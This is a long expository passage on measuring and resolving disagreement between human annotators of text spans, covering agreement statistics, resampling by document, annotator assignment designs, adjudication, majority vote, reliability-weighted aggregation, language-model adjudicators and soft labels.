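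If two annotators have 60 per cent agreement, either of them could be unusual, or the task could simply be hard. A third annotator would help distinguish these cases. For example, if one of the three is unusual, agreement between the pairs might be 85, 60 and 60 per cent, with the unusual annotator in both of the 60 per cent pairs.

Real groups can differ by this much, as the crowd workers who annotated restaurant reviews did, although each group also had different sentences.

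### Independent and shared errors

Suppose two annotators decide whether each capitalised phrase in a list is a name, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If they err independently, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of the phrases and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so they also agree when both are wrong, which brings their agreement to 82 per cent. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100 per cent, but each is still right only 90 per cent of the time.

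Agreement between two annotators sets a lower limit on their average error rate, but no useful upper limit. When they answer a yes/no question differently, exactly one of them is wrong, so 82 per cent agreement means an average error rate of at least 9 per cent. The rate could be much higher, because both may be wrong on any number of the questions where they agree. Agreement also doesn't show who made the errors. Even if their errors are independent, 82 per cent agreement is equally consistent with two annotators who are each right 90 per cent of the time and with one who is always right and one who is right 82 per cent of the time.

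With three annotators, pairwise agreement can show whether all three are equally accurate or one is more accurate than the others, as long as their errors are independent. If all three are right 90 per cent of the time, every pair agrees on 82 per cent of labels. If A is always right and B and C are each right 82 per cent of the time, A agrees with each of them on 82 per cent, but B and C agree with each other on only 70 per cent.

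Errors on real spans are not fully independent, probably because some details are easy for anyone to overlook. Among clinicians who marked nursing notes, two jointly missed 6 per cent of details and three jointly missed 2 per cent. If they had missed details independently, those figures would have been about 3.6 and 0.7 per cent.

Working together can also make annotators' errors more alike. For *Konooz* (2025), a corpus of names in Arabic dialects, a second person annotated about 7 per cent of the text, and F1 between annotators was 0.99 for names of both people and organisations. The paper attributes this partly to continuous feedback from native speakers and regular discussions. Such feedback may make annotators more accurate or only more similar, and either would raise agreement.

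### Confidence intervals and resampling by document

James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every agreement figure. If two annotators agree on 85 per cent of 200 independent items, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 80 to 90 per cent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

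Spans from one document are rarely independent, since one unclear rule can cause a dozen disagreements in the same article. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per document and ρ is the correlation between items from the same document. If the 200 items come from ten documents of 20 items each and ρ is 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large. The interval widens to about 8 points either way, and the 200 items give the same precision as 69 independent ones.

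Resampling by document, a form of the bootstrap, gives an interval without requiring an estimate of ρ, and it also works for F1 and gamma. If two people both annotated 40 documents, a program draws 40 of them at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps both annotators' spans for each document drawn, adds up the matched and unmatched spans, and calculates F1. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. Drawing individual spans instead would break up the clusters and usually make the interval too narrow. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle to significance tests in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. When they randomly swap two translation systems' labels, they swap all segments of a document together.

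The bootstrap can't produce disagreements that the sample doesn't contain. In *Konooz*, the two annotators agreed on all 71 laws, so every resample would also show perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate of disagreement at 3 divided by the number of cases, so the rate for laws could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

Resampling documents also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of annotators. Resampling annotators in the same way requires a larger pool, because with only two, half the draws would pair an annotator with themselves.

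Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this omission on labels for whole texts, not spans. In one of their datasets, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The team simulated a model that answers as people do and compared it with a copy in which 30 per cent of the answers were randomly altered. With 5,000 judgements, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for every conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. The second method is more realistic because people carry their habits from one text to the next, and ignoring those habits made the evidence look stronger than it was.

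### Four ways to assign annotators

A project that can pay for 200 document annotations could annotate 100 documents twice, or 20 documents twice and another 160 once. It also has to decide which annotators to pair.

| Design | One annotator's habits | Drift over time |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair | The two visibly differ, but either could be the unusual one | Visible if one person drifts, hidden if both drift together |
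| Rotating pairs | Visible, because each person has several partners | Visible unless the whole pool drifts together |
| Lead annotator with a checker | Visible only where the checker objects | Visible only if the checker keeps to the original rules |
| Shared subset, one annotator for the rest | Visible in the subset if at least three people share it | Visible only if the shared documents span the whole project |

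Using the same two annotators throughout gives the most precise estimate of agreement between those two people. But if they discuss their differences for months, their agreement may rise while the meaning of a label gradually shifts. One way to check for this is to have each of them re-annotate some early documents near the end, without seeing their original labels.

Rotating annotators through different pairs takes no extra annotation. Five annotators form ten pairs, and if each pair takes ten documents, the project still covers 100 documents twice. Each pair's agreement score is imprecise, but every annotator is compared with four partners over 40 documents. In their 2024 study, Riley and colleagues rotated seven professional translators through seven sets of English–German translations, with three people marking errors in each set, so 14 of the 21 possible pairs worked on the same text.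 For English–Chinese, two separate groups of three each took half the documents, so only 6 of the 15 possible pairs shared any text. If one of these groups marks more errors than the other, the cause may be the people or the documents.

Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, call a design crossed if everyone annotates everything and nested if different people annotate different material. A crossed design lets researchers estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in the data. When Bayerl and Paul did this for an older study in which four teams transcribed speech sounds, the choice of team by itself accounted for 0.4 per cent of the variance, compared with 34 per cent for the level of detail required and 26 per cent for the consonant. Annotators are therefore not always the main source of variation, though four teams are a small sample and the task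 did not involve text spans.

Some annotator habits are visible without double annotation. *MockConf* (2025), which presents a dataset of speeches aligned with student interpreters' versions of them, compared annotators' span lengths and found that two annotators marked much shorter spans than the others. The paper suggests that these two may have understood the line between translation and non-translation differently, or may not have followed the guidelines. Comparing span lengths takes little work, but it is fair only if the annotators had similar texts.

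A checker changes the lead annotator's work considerably. In Riley and colleagues' re-annotation study, translators who reviewed a colleague's marks deleted 25 per cent of them in Chinese–English and 21 per cent in English–German, and added new marks equal to 59 and 55 per cent of the original number. Translators who reviewed their own work also added many marks, though fewer, so much of a checker's benefit may come simply from a second look.

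The review probably improved the annotations. Before it, separate annotators had a character-level F1 of 0.31 in Chinese–English and 0.32 in English–German. When one annotator had reviewed their own work and another had reviewed a third person's, F1 was 0.36 and 0.39, respectively. People who mark more text overlap more by chance, which could explain part of the rise, but agreement on which of two translations was better also rose. However, a checked annotation provides no independent agreement figure.

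The last design, a shared subset, saves annotation work but often leaves little data for measuring agreement on rare labels. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, four annotators all marked the same ten documents and divided the rest among themselves. The full dataset has 42 passages labelled as incoherent in 137 documents, or about three per ten documents. If the shared documents are typical, the pairwise F1 of 0.69 for this label is based on only a few passages.

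The choice of second annotator also matters. For *Padārtha* (2026), a dataset of names in Sanskrit verse, the second annotator was a postdoctoral grammarian who had never seen the project's index of names. The grammarian's spans matched the main annotator's with an F1 of 0.81 on 1,000 verses. This is a harder test than comparing two people who wrote the guidelines together, but it still involves only one pair of annotators.

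A subset is most informative when it covers the whole collection and the whole working period. The *Konooz* team covered the collection by choosing its 7 per cent at random from every domain and dialect. The working period matters because the pool of annotators may change during a project. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic language, began with six students, but only three were still available for the last step, marking the toxic spans. An agreement figure for the six students' earlier labels would not measure agreement on the spans.

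### Why larger groups report lower agreement

*What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) combines 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies of word senses, intonation and speech sounds. None of these results concerns text spans. Studies with more annotators reported lower agreement overall, and separately for word senses and intonation, but not for speech sounds. Trained annotators agreed on 81 per cent of items on average and untrained ones on 70 per cent. With intensive training, agreement was 86 per cent, based on only five studies.

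Adding annotators lowers the share of items on which everyone agrees, but it does not in itself lower average pairwise agreement. If a project draws annotators at random from one population, the expected pairwise average is the same for two people as for twenty. For independent annotators who are right 90 per cent of the time, everyone agrees on 82 per cent of items with two people, 73 per cent with three and 59 per cent with five. Studies in the meta-analysis that used this stricter measure averaged 62 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for those that used pairwise agreement. Most used pairwise agreement, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

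Bayerl and Paul suggest that small groups do not cover the full range of possible readings. This would raise average agreement only if the members of small groups are more alike than people drawn at random, which is plausible when two colleagues annotate their own dataset. The intonation studies provide weak evidence that similar annotators agree more. Agreement was 87 per cent both in groups of experts and in groups of novices, but only 78 per cent in mixed groups.

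Bayerl and Paul recommend five or more annotators when quality is critical, and three or four otherwise. They also advise measuring agreement again at regular intervals and retraining annotators, because earlier research on speech and language ratings suggests that the effects of training fade.

### Pooled labels are more reliable than single ones

Agreement between two people measures the reliability of one person's labels, but many datasets publish labels that combine several people's work. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers should also report the reliability of the combined labels. Their example is WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs whose similarity 13 people had rated from 1 to 10. They repeated the study twice with new raters and compared the results. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings and 0.940 between averages of 13 ratings.

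For averages, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts this improvement. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the mean of k ratings is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.574, the formula gives 0.73 for two raters, 0.80 for three and 0.95 for 13, so most of the gain comes from the first few raters.

Spans have no average, however, and Wong and Paritosh know of no corresponding formula for majority votes. Their direct method would still work on spans. Two separate groups annotate the same text, each produces a final version, and the researchers measure agreement between the two. This is expensive, since even groups of two require four annotators.

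Pooling labels also removes only the errors that annotators don't share. When three annotators are each right on 90 per cent of yes/no decisions, their majority is right on 97 per cent if they err independently, but on only 90 per cent if they all make the same errors. When two annotators disagree, there is no majority. The agreement figure may therefore understate the reliability of the combined labels in a shared subset. It is a fairer guide to the text that one person annotated alone.

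### When a model learns the annotator

A model can learn one annotator's habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowd workers. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24 per cent of the examples. A language model trained to recognise the most productive writers identified this person's questions with an F1 of 0.8. Including the writer's identity with each question raised a question-answering model's accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent.

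Geva and colleagues then tested models on questions by people whose work was not in the training data. On questions from five groups of occasional OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Results for the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether some writers' questions were just harder, they moved a small share of one person's questions into the training data. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the models had been unfamiliar with the writer's style. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test data.

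These results are not from span annotation, where the effect is probably smaller because annotators don't write the text and so leave fewer traces in it. But a model can still learn that its annotator always includes adjectives or leaves out titles. If the same person annotated the test set, the model is rewarded for reproducing that habit, and measuring that person's agreement on the test set with a colleague who shares the habit would not reveal it.

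### How many annotators are enough

Recent studies give very different numbers because they were designed to answer different questions. In 2024, Riley and colleagues studied how to rank translation systems so that a repeat of the study would give the same order. Theirs is the only one of these studies based on marked spans. On a fixed budget, annotating each document once gave more stable rankings than annotating half as many documents twice. Differences between documents mattered more than differences between the annotators, who were professional translators. However, a stable ranking can still be wrong, and annotating each document only once provides no measure of agreement.

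Studies of labels for whole texts often find benefits from using more annotators per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible than fewer responses on more items. Work by Pandita and colleagues helps to explain why the translation result differs. When they resampled whole batches of social media comments together with their raters, one rating per comment was the best use of the budget for accuracy and F1, which compare single answers, but most measures that compare the full spread of people's answers required 10 to 40 ratings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far annotators split into opposing camps, found little improvement beyond about 20 ratings per item.

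*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends using at least three human annotators to test whether a language model can replace them, because with two, the test only shows which annotator the model resembles more.

If a span dataset is meant to have one final set of labels, these results support assigning one annotator to most of the text and at least three, preferably five, to a shared subset spread across the project. Twenty annotators per document would make sense only if the dataset is meant to record how readers differ.

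## What annotators disagree about, and how one answer is chosen

Annotators who mark names disagree mostly about the label or about whether there is a name at all, and less often about where the name starts and ends. Peng and colleagues compared pairs of annotations of the same texts in English, Danish and Bavarian. In every comparison, the first two kinds together made up more than 85 per cent of disagreements. Most of the English disagreements were about the label, often whether a name was a location or an organisation. Cases where only one annotator marked a name were much more common in Bavarian.

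Boundaries probably matter more when spans are long, because there are few ways to misplace the boundaries of a one- or two-word name. But even with long spans, annotators may differ most about whether there is anything to mark. In *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two people independently marked causes and effects in passages from medical abstracts. Where their relations could be paired, the spans had an average token F1 of 0.92 for causes and 0.85 for effects. Raw agreement on whether a passage contained a causal relation was 90 per cent, but kappa was only 0.48. If both annotators labelled about the same number of passages as causal, these two figures imply an F1 of little more than 0.5 for causal passages.

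Peng and colleagues also studied why annotators disagreed about names. One computational linguist per language sorted a sample of the disagreements into three groups.

| Cause | English (200) | Danish (118) | Bavarian (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | 19 (9.5%) | 7 (6%) | 10 (16%) |
| Different guidelines | 160 (80%) | 62 (53%) | 11 (17%) |
| Annotator error | 21 (10.5%) | 49 (42%) | 43 (67%) |

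The English sample compares the original CoNLL-2003 labels with a 2023 correction, and the Danish sample compares two published versions of the same texts. Only the Bavarian sample compares labels from two people who worked independently, before anyone had resolved their differences.

Much of the contrast comes from how the two sets of labels were produced. The team behind the English correction started from existing labels, fixed mistakes and changed some rules, for example by labelling national sports teams as organisations instead of locations. Each rule change affects every name it covers, so a few changes can produce most of the differences. Mistakes the team missed are in both versions, so they don't count as disagreements. The Bavarian annotators shared one set of guidelines, so fewer of their differences came from the rules, and each person's mistakes were still in the data.

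A new dataset with two annotators will usually resemble the Bavarian case more than the English one, but the 67 per cent figure is rough. It is based on only 64 cases, so it could be off by about 12 points by chance, and it depends on one person's judgement. When two assessors sorted 50 of the English cases, their kappa was 0.62. They found it hardest to tell whether an annotator lacked knowledge or the text lacked context. Some "errors" also come from the annotation scheme. Most of the Danish ones involve hyphenated words such as "Vejle-Ikast", which joins the names of two sports clubs and fits no single label well.

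How to resolve a disagreement depends on its cause. If an annotator slipped, a second look is enough. If the guidelines have a gap, the team has to write a new rule and apply it to the whole dataset, including passages where the annotators agreed. If the text is ambiguous, any single answer discards a defensible reading. *BAIT* attributes some of its disagreements to ambiguity, since two trained annotators can differ in good faith over whether a passage triggers a bias.

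### A third person, a discussion or a senior annotator

The most familiar method is to have a third person, the adjudicator, compare the two versions and settle each difference. This takes some of an expert's time, and the final version depends partly on the adjudicator's reading, so projects differ in how much power they give that person. For *SemClinBr* (2020), a dataset of Portuguese clinical notes, the adjudicator could neither remove a mark that both annotators had made nor add a new one, so that the gold standard would not rest on one person's opinion. Under this rule, anything both annotators overlooked stays unmarked.

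*Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016), a dataset of sentence structure, gave its judges more freedom. They could choose a third answer, correct mistakes that both earlier people had missed and record acceptable alternatives. Choosing a third answer is useful for spans too. If one annotator marks "pain" and another marks "severe chest pain since Tuesday", the best span may be "severe chest pain". The *PubMedCausal* panel could adjust boundaries this way when a span did not capture the full cause or effect.

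*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) warns that people who start from an existing annotation can be biased towards it. An adjudicator who sees two proposed answers may therefore not look for a third. A project can avoid this by asking the adjudicator to annotate the disputed passage before seeing the other versions, although this takes longer.

The choice of which cases to adjudicate can also affect the outcome. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), which concerns labels for model outputs rather than spans, describes two rounds of adjudication. The first covered only cases in which the human label differed from an automatic classifier's, and the adjudicator sided with the classifier in all 13. The second covered every case in which the classifier and two annotators were not unanimous, a rule the researchers set in advance. A new adjudicator, who saw none of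 the earlier labels, disagreed with the classifier in 6 of 15 cases. The two rounds differed in other ways too, but the first could not have corrected a mistake that the annotator and the classifier shared.

Two annotators can resolve their disagreements by discussion, without a third person. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), a dataset of false statements in three languages, two native speakers per language discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one label. Discussion works well for correcting slips and also reveals where the guidelines are unclear. However, it takes up two people's time, and the more senior or more stubborn annotator may win arguments that should have been left unresolved. Recording whose answer was chosen each time would at least show whether one annotator usually prevailed.

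In many projects, the senior annotator's version stands. Levine and Zeldes (2025) used this approach for part of the training data in *GUMBridge*, their dataset of links between noun phrases. Students annotated the texts in class, and Levine and Zeldes corrected the results. This takes one expert pass per text and gives the dataset a consistent style, but the labels reflect the expert's habits and any student errors the expert left in place.

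### When an annotator also adjudicates

Small teams often have nobody left to act as a neutral judge. *Subjectivity in the Annotation of Bridging Anaphora* (Levine and Zeldes, 2025) gives detailed counts from one such case, the pilot for *GUMBridge*. Bridging is the link between "the door" and "a house" when a text mentions a house and then says that the door is red. The reader knows which door is meant only because of the house.

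The texts already had their noun phrases marked, so the annotators did not have to place boundaries. They decided which phrases depended on an earlier one, which earlier phrase that was, and which of 11 types of link applied. One of the two authors, annotator A, annotated all 26 documents. Eight linguistics students, together called annotator B, divided the second annotation among themselves.

Annotators A and B agreed completely on only 61 links. In another 35 cases they linked the same phrase but chose different link types, and in 37 they linked it to different earlier phrases. A alone marked 257 phrases and B alone marked 172, so F1 for finding the phrases was 0.38. Some differences came from background knowledge. One annotator linked "Leucippus and Democritus" to an earlier mention of ancient Greek philosophers but did not link "Aristotle", apparently because readers would already know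 that name.

On review, 64 of the 172 phrases that only B had marked (37 per cent) were found acceptable. The final version has 401 links. If it includes all 133 phrases that both had marked, and the review added none of its own, then 204 of the 257 phrases that only A had marked (79 per cent) were also kept. On these assumptions, the four simplest ways to combine the annotations compare with the final version as follows.

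| Version | Phrases marked | Share accepted on review | Share of the final version included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what both marked | 133 | 100% | 33% |
| Annotator B | 305 | 65% | 49% |
| Annotator A | 390 | 86% | 84% |
| Everything either marked | 562 | 71% | 100% |

Levine and Zeldes argue that annotators should mark links generously and remove the false ones on review, because bridging is rare and a link that nobody marks at first will probably stay unmarked. Their figures support this. Annotator A knew the scheme better than anyone but still missed at least 64 of the 401 links, and the final version has almost twice as many links as an earlier annotation of the same texts, which had 222.

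It is less clear why so many more of A's marks survived. A may have been more accurate than the students, who each annotated only two to four documents, or the reviewer may have shared A's reading of the guidelines. Levine and Zeldes do not say who did the review, but they are the paper's only authors, and one of them was A. An annotator who reviews their own disagreements with others may repeat their first judgement for the same reasons.

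If A did adjudicate, A's close match with the final version (an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.56 for B) is poor evidence of accuracy, because A influenced that version both as annotator and as adjudicator. Any claim that an expert outperforms a model on that test set would be weak for the same reason. The arrangement can still be reasonable, because when a scheme is new, its author may be the only person who knows what a label is supposed to mean. The team can hide which annotator made each mark and ask an outsider to decide a sample of the differences under the same conditions. If the outsider accepts each annotator's marks at rates similar to the first adjudicator's, favouritism is unlikely to explain A's closer match.

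After the adjudicated pilot, Levine and Zeldes extended the guidelines and revised the test set again, and the number of links per 1,000 tokens rose from 15.4 to 18.6. Some of the rise may come from added texts, since the set also grew from 26,000 to 30,000 tokens. They also removed one source of disagreement by changing the scheme. In the pilot, annotators had to choose one type for each link, even when more than one applied. For example, the seed that a basil plant grows from is both a part of the plant and its origin. The full dataset allows several types per link, and 811 of its 5,698 links have more than one.

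### Union, intersection and majority vote

A program can also combine annotations without anyone rereading the text. Union keeps everything that at least one annotator marked, and intersection keeps only what all of them marked. Union misses fewer spans but keeps every false mark. Intersection drops false marks that only one annotator made, but it also loses any real span that one of them overlooked. Union suits removing names from medical records, where a missed name may do more harm than an unnecessary deletion. Intersection is better for collecting clear examples of a category.

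Taking the intersection or union of span annotations also requires choosing whether to combine whole spans or individual tokens. If only identical spans count as shared, "forests" and "extensive forests" have no intersection, and the habitat is lost from the dataset. Combining tokens avoids this but can settle a disagreement without anyone considering it. In the NIH sentence, the intersection of the tokens is "the NIH campus" and "MD", which matches annotator 1's two places, while the union is "the NIH campus in MD", which matches annotator 2's single place.

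With three or more annotators, a common compromise is to keep each token that most of them marked. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) uses this method for hallucinations, which are passages in a language model's answer that the source material doesn't support. Three people annotated each answer, and a token went into the gold standard if at least two of them had marked it.

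Majority vote on tokens can create spans that nobody marked. Suppose a model's answer says that a composer was "born in 1947 in Vienna", and three annotators mark the false part differently:

| | born | in | 1947 | in | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Annotator 2 | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Annotator 3 | | | | | ✓ |
| Votes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The vote splits annotator 2's single span into two, "1947" and "Vienna", although nobody marked "1947" on its own. The split happens to be sensible here because the date and the place are separate facts. But if the last three columns were "Marks and Spencer", the same votes would wrongly split the shop's name into two spans, "Marks" and "Spencer".

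Marking the first token of each span differently from the rest is a common way to separate adjacent spans, but it can leave the vote tied. The word "1947" is now inside a span for annotator 1, at the beginning of one for annotator 2 and outside any span for annotator 3. A program that resolves this three-way tie as "inside" produces a span with no beginning.

Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, counted such invalid spans in three crowd-annotated datasets. Majority vote produced 81 in news texts with 5,144 correct names, 40 in medical abstracts with 349 correct descriptions of patients, and 9 in texts with 57 correct arguments. Relative to the number of correct spans, invalid spans were more common in the datasets with longer spans. *Modeling sequential annotations for sequence labeling with crowds* (2022) avoids them by considering several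 possible labels for tokens on which annotators disagree, then choosing a sequence that forms valid spans.

Missed spans were a much larger problem. Majority vote missed 1,775 of the 5,144 names completely, but marked a name where there was none only 100 times. This is because voting strengthens whatever most people do. If five workers each independently notice 60 per cent of the names, a majority notices 68 per cent of them, but if each notices only 40 per cent, the figure falls to 32 per cent.

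Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, point out that voting also depends on several people giving exactly the same answer, which becomes rare as the number of possible answers grows. They therefore use the distances between annotations, so that near matches also count as support. A program can then select one annotator's whole version, which guarantees that somebody intended the result, or merge several versions. They advise against combining labels when the instructions are ambiguous, when the task is largely subjective, or when annotators share a bias, which combining can strengthen.

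### Weighting annotators by their reliability

An ordinary vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing the correct answers. A typical version starts by guessing the correct labels, for example by majority vote. It compares each annotator's labels with these guesses to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label when each label is correct. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability that each label is correct, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

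Suppose that 5 per cent of tokens belong to names. Annotator A marks 90 per cent of these, B and C each mark 50 per cent, and all three wrongly mark 1 per cent of the other tokens. If only A marks a token, the two possibilities have these weights:

- part of a name: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0113
- not part of a name: 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0093

The probability that the token belongs to a name is therefore 0.0113/(0.0113 + 0.0093), or 55 per cent, so the method keeps it even though two of the three annotators left it blank. If only B marks a token, the probability is 12 per cent, because A would probably have noticed a real name.

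When no correct answers are known, this method needs at least three annotators. For a yes/no decision, two annotators give three independent numbers: the shares of tokens that both marked, that only the first marked and that only the second marked. The model has five unknowns (the true share of positive tokens and two error rates for each annotator), so many solutions fit the data equally well. With three annotators, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

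Dawid and Skene's method treats each token separately, so it can also produce invalid spans. In 2017 Nguyen and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, in which the probability of each correct label depends on the one before it, and described each annotator more simply, with one accuracy per label. Simpson and Gurevych made each annotator's label depend on that annotator's previous label as well. Their model can represent someone who makes spans too long or splits them. It also gives almost no probability to an "inside" label directly after an "outside" one.

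A more detailed description of an annotator requires more data. With four types of name, there are nine possible labels, one for tokens outside any name and two for each type. Nguyen and colleagues then describe each annotator with 9 numbers, Dawid and Skene with 81, and Simpson and Gurevych with 729. The table shows F1 against the gold labels, with partial credit for spans describing patients and exact matching for names and arguments.

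| Method | Names | Patients | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 67.3 | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| Majority vote | 65.4 | 64.3 | 34.8 |
| Dawid and Skene | 74.4 | 68.7 | 47.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 74.2 | 71.0 | 40.0 |
| Simpson and Gurevych | 77.4 | 72.8 | 60.1 |

Weighting the workers helped on all three tasks. Taking the order of labels into account did not always help, since Nguyen and colleagues' model did no better than Dawid and Skene's on names and did worse on arguments. Simpson and Gurevych's model missed 686 names, compared with 1,775 for majority vote, but it also marked 357 names where there were none, compared with 100 for majority vote. On arguments, it combined about five workers' labels and only equalled the best worker, though a project without gold labels wouldn't know who that was. Simpson and Gurevych also used gold labels to tune their model's settings, so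 a project without them might get worse results.

All these models assume that, once the correct label is known, one annotator's errors give no information about another's. Simpson and Gurevych call this a strong assumption but expect it to do little harm, because it seldom changes which label is most probable. The assumption is riskier when an unclear guideline misleads most of the annotators. Those annotators then agree with each other, so the model may rate them as reliable and give less weight to the one person who is right. A small set of carefully checked answers can help prevent this.

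### Language models as adjudicators

Negi and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace both the vote and the human judge. Three models annotated opinions in restaurant and laptop reviews. The best model then received the text with all three annotations and wrote a final version. In the simpler task, each opinion consisted of a target, a phrase expressing the opinion, and a sentiment. The harder task added a category and allowed for targets or opinions that the text only implies.

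The comparison included exact voting, which kept an opinion only if at least two models produced it in identical form. It also included a more flexible version that grouped opinions with the same sentiment and overlapping spans, and another that voted separately on each part of an opinion.

With the largest models, of about 30 billion parameters, adjudication clearly improved F1 on the harder task. For restaurants, the best single annotator had an F1 of 28.4, exact voting 27.3 and the adjudicating model 40.5. For laptops, which have 112 categories instead of 12, the figures were 15.8, 12.1 and 19.0. On the simpler task, the adjudicator improved on the best annotator by less than two points, and exact voting did better than the adjudicator on two of the four datasets.

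For restaurants, most of the improvement was in the categories. Their F1 rose from 54.9 to 71.8, while F1 rose only from 69.4 to 72.7 for targets and from 64.1 to 64.6 for opinion phrases. For laptops, all three rose by four to six points. The restaurant categories may have improved so much because Negi and colleagues tuned the adjudicator's prompt on additional human-labelled examples, which the voting didn't use, so the prompt could incorporate the dataset's conventions.

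Unlike a vote, the adjudicating model can reread the text and add something that no annotator proposed. About a third of its final opinions on the harder task contained such an addition, but very few did on the simpler task. These additions can fill in something every annotator missed, but the adjudicator can also break the task's rules. In the sentence "It arrived so fast and customer service was great", one model gave "delivery" as the target of "fast" and another gave "arrival". The task required targets to appear in the text, and neither word does. Flexible voting dropped both because they don't overlap, but the adjudicator kept "delivery". A simple check that every span occurs word for word in the text would have caught this.

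The adjudicating model was also one of the annotators, and Negi and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias it towards its own answers, as can happen when a human annotator adjudicates. Using a model to adjudicate is also not necessarily more accurate than taking a vote. With medium-sized models, adjudication lowered F1 on one restaurant dataset from the best annotator's 63.4 to 61.7. Replacing the adjudicator with a smaller model trained to reason step by step raised F1 to 66.5.

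The main attraction of using a model to adjudicate is the low cost, about two to four US cents per sentence for three annotations and the adjudication. But all the annotations in this test came from models, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would settle differences between people. A model adjudicator might also pull the gold standard away from human readings. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), separate rounds of human annotation of translation errors agreed with an F1 of 0.45 for overlapping spans, while each of four models scored only 0.30 or 0.31 against the human annotations. A project that wants a model to adjudicate should therefore have a person decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the model's choice.

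### Keeping every annotation

All these methods produce a single answer. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues that this is often a mistake, because many questions about language have more than one plausible answer. Choosing one removes the others from the training data and penalises models in testing for giving them. Plank cites a study of whether one sentence follows from another that found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of the data. *SemClinBr* excluded documents with low agreement from its gold standard, but Plank notes that such filtering wastes data and can make the trained model worse.

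The alternative is to publish each annotator's version, at least for part of the dataset. Developers can then calculate soft labels, which give each possible answer a probability. *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift* describes the simplest method, which is to divide the votes for each label by the number of annotations. In the sentence about the composer, "1947" and "Vienna" would each get 2/3, and the other three words would each get 1/3.

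Mu-SHROOM, a competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), scored spans in this way. In it, 43 teams built systems to find hallucinations in language models' answers in 14 languages. Its predecessor, *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), asked five annotators whether each output as a whole was a hallucination and used the majority's answer as the gold label, although the annotators often disagreed. Mu-SHROOM asked annotators to mark spans instead, and Vazquez and colleagues also report high disagreement.

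Mu-SHROOM used two scores, one for "hard" labels and one for "soft" labels. A hard label covers text that more than half of the annotators marked, and a soft label covers text that at least one marked (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). The hard-label score was the number of characters in both the system's spans and the gold standard, divided by the number in either. In the composer example, the hard labels are "1947" and "Vienna", ten characters in all. A system that marks "1947 in Vienna", which is 14 characters with spaces, scores 10/14, or 0.71. The soft-label score was the correlation between the system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it (*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025).

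The correlation is higher when a system ranks doubtful passages below clear ones, which the hard score doesn't measure. But a high correlation doesn't mean the probabilities are right. A system that gave every character a probability equal to half the share of annotators who marked it would still have a perfect correlation.

Soft labels for characters or tokens also don't record which spans each annotator marked. If one annotator had marked "born in 1947 in Vienna", another "1947" and the third "Vienna", every word would have received the same number of votes as before, although the annotators had marked different spans. Soft labels therefore can't replace the original annotations, which show who saw one error and who saw two.

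The main objection to keeping all annotations is that some of the variation is error. If one of three annotators overlooks an obvious name, the name gets a soft label of 2/3, the same as a name that one of them deliberately left unmarked. A model trained on these labels will be less certain about both, although only the second is doubtful. Plank distinguishes variation from errors such as lapses of attention, but calls separating them an open challenge. The figures from Peng and colleagues suggest that the objection is strongest for new datasets of names. In the Bavarian sample, errors outnumbered ambiguous texts by more than four to one.

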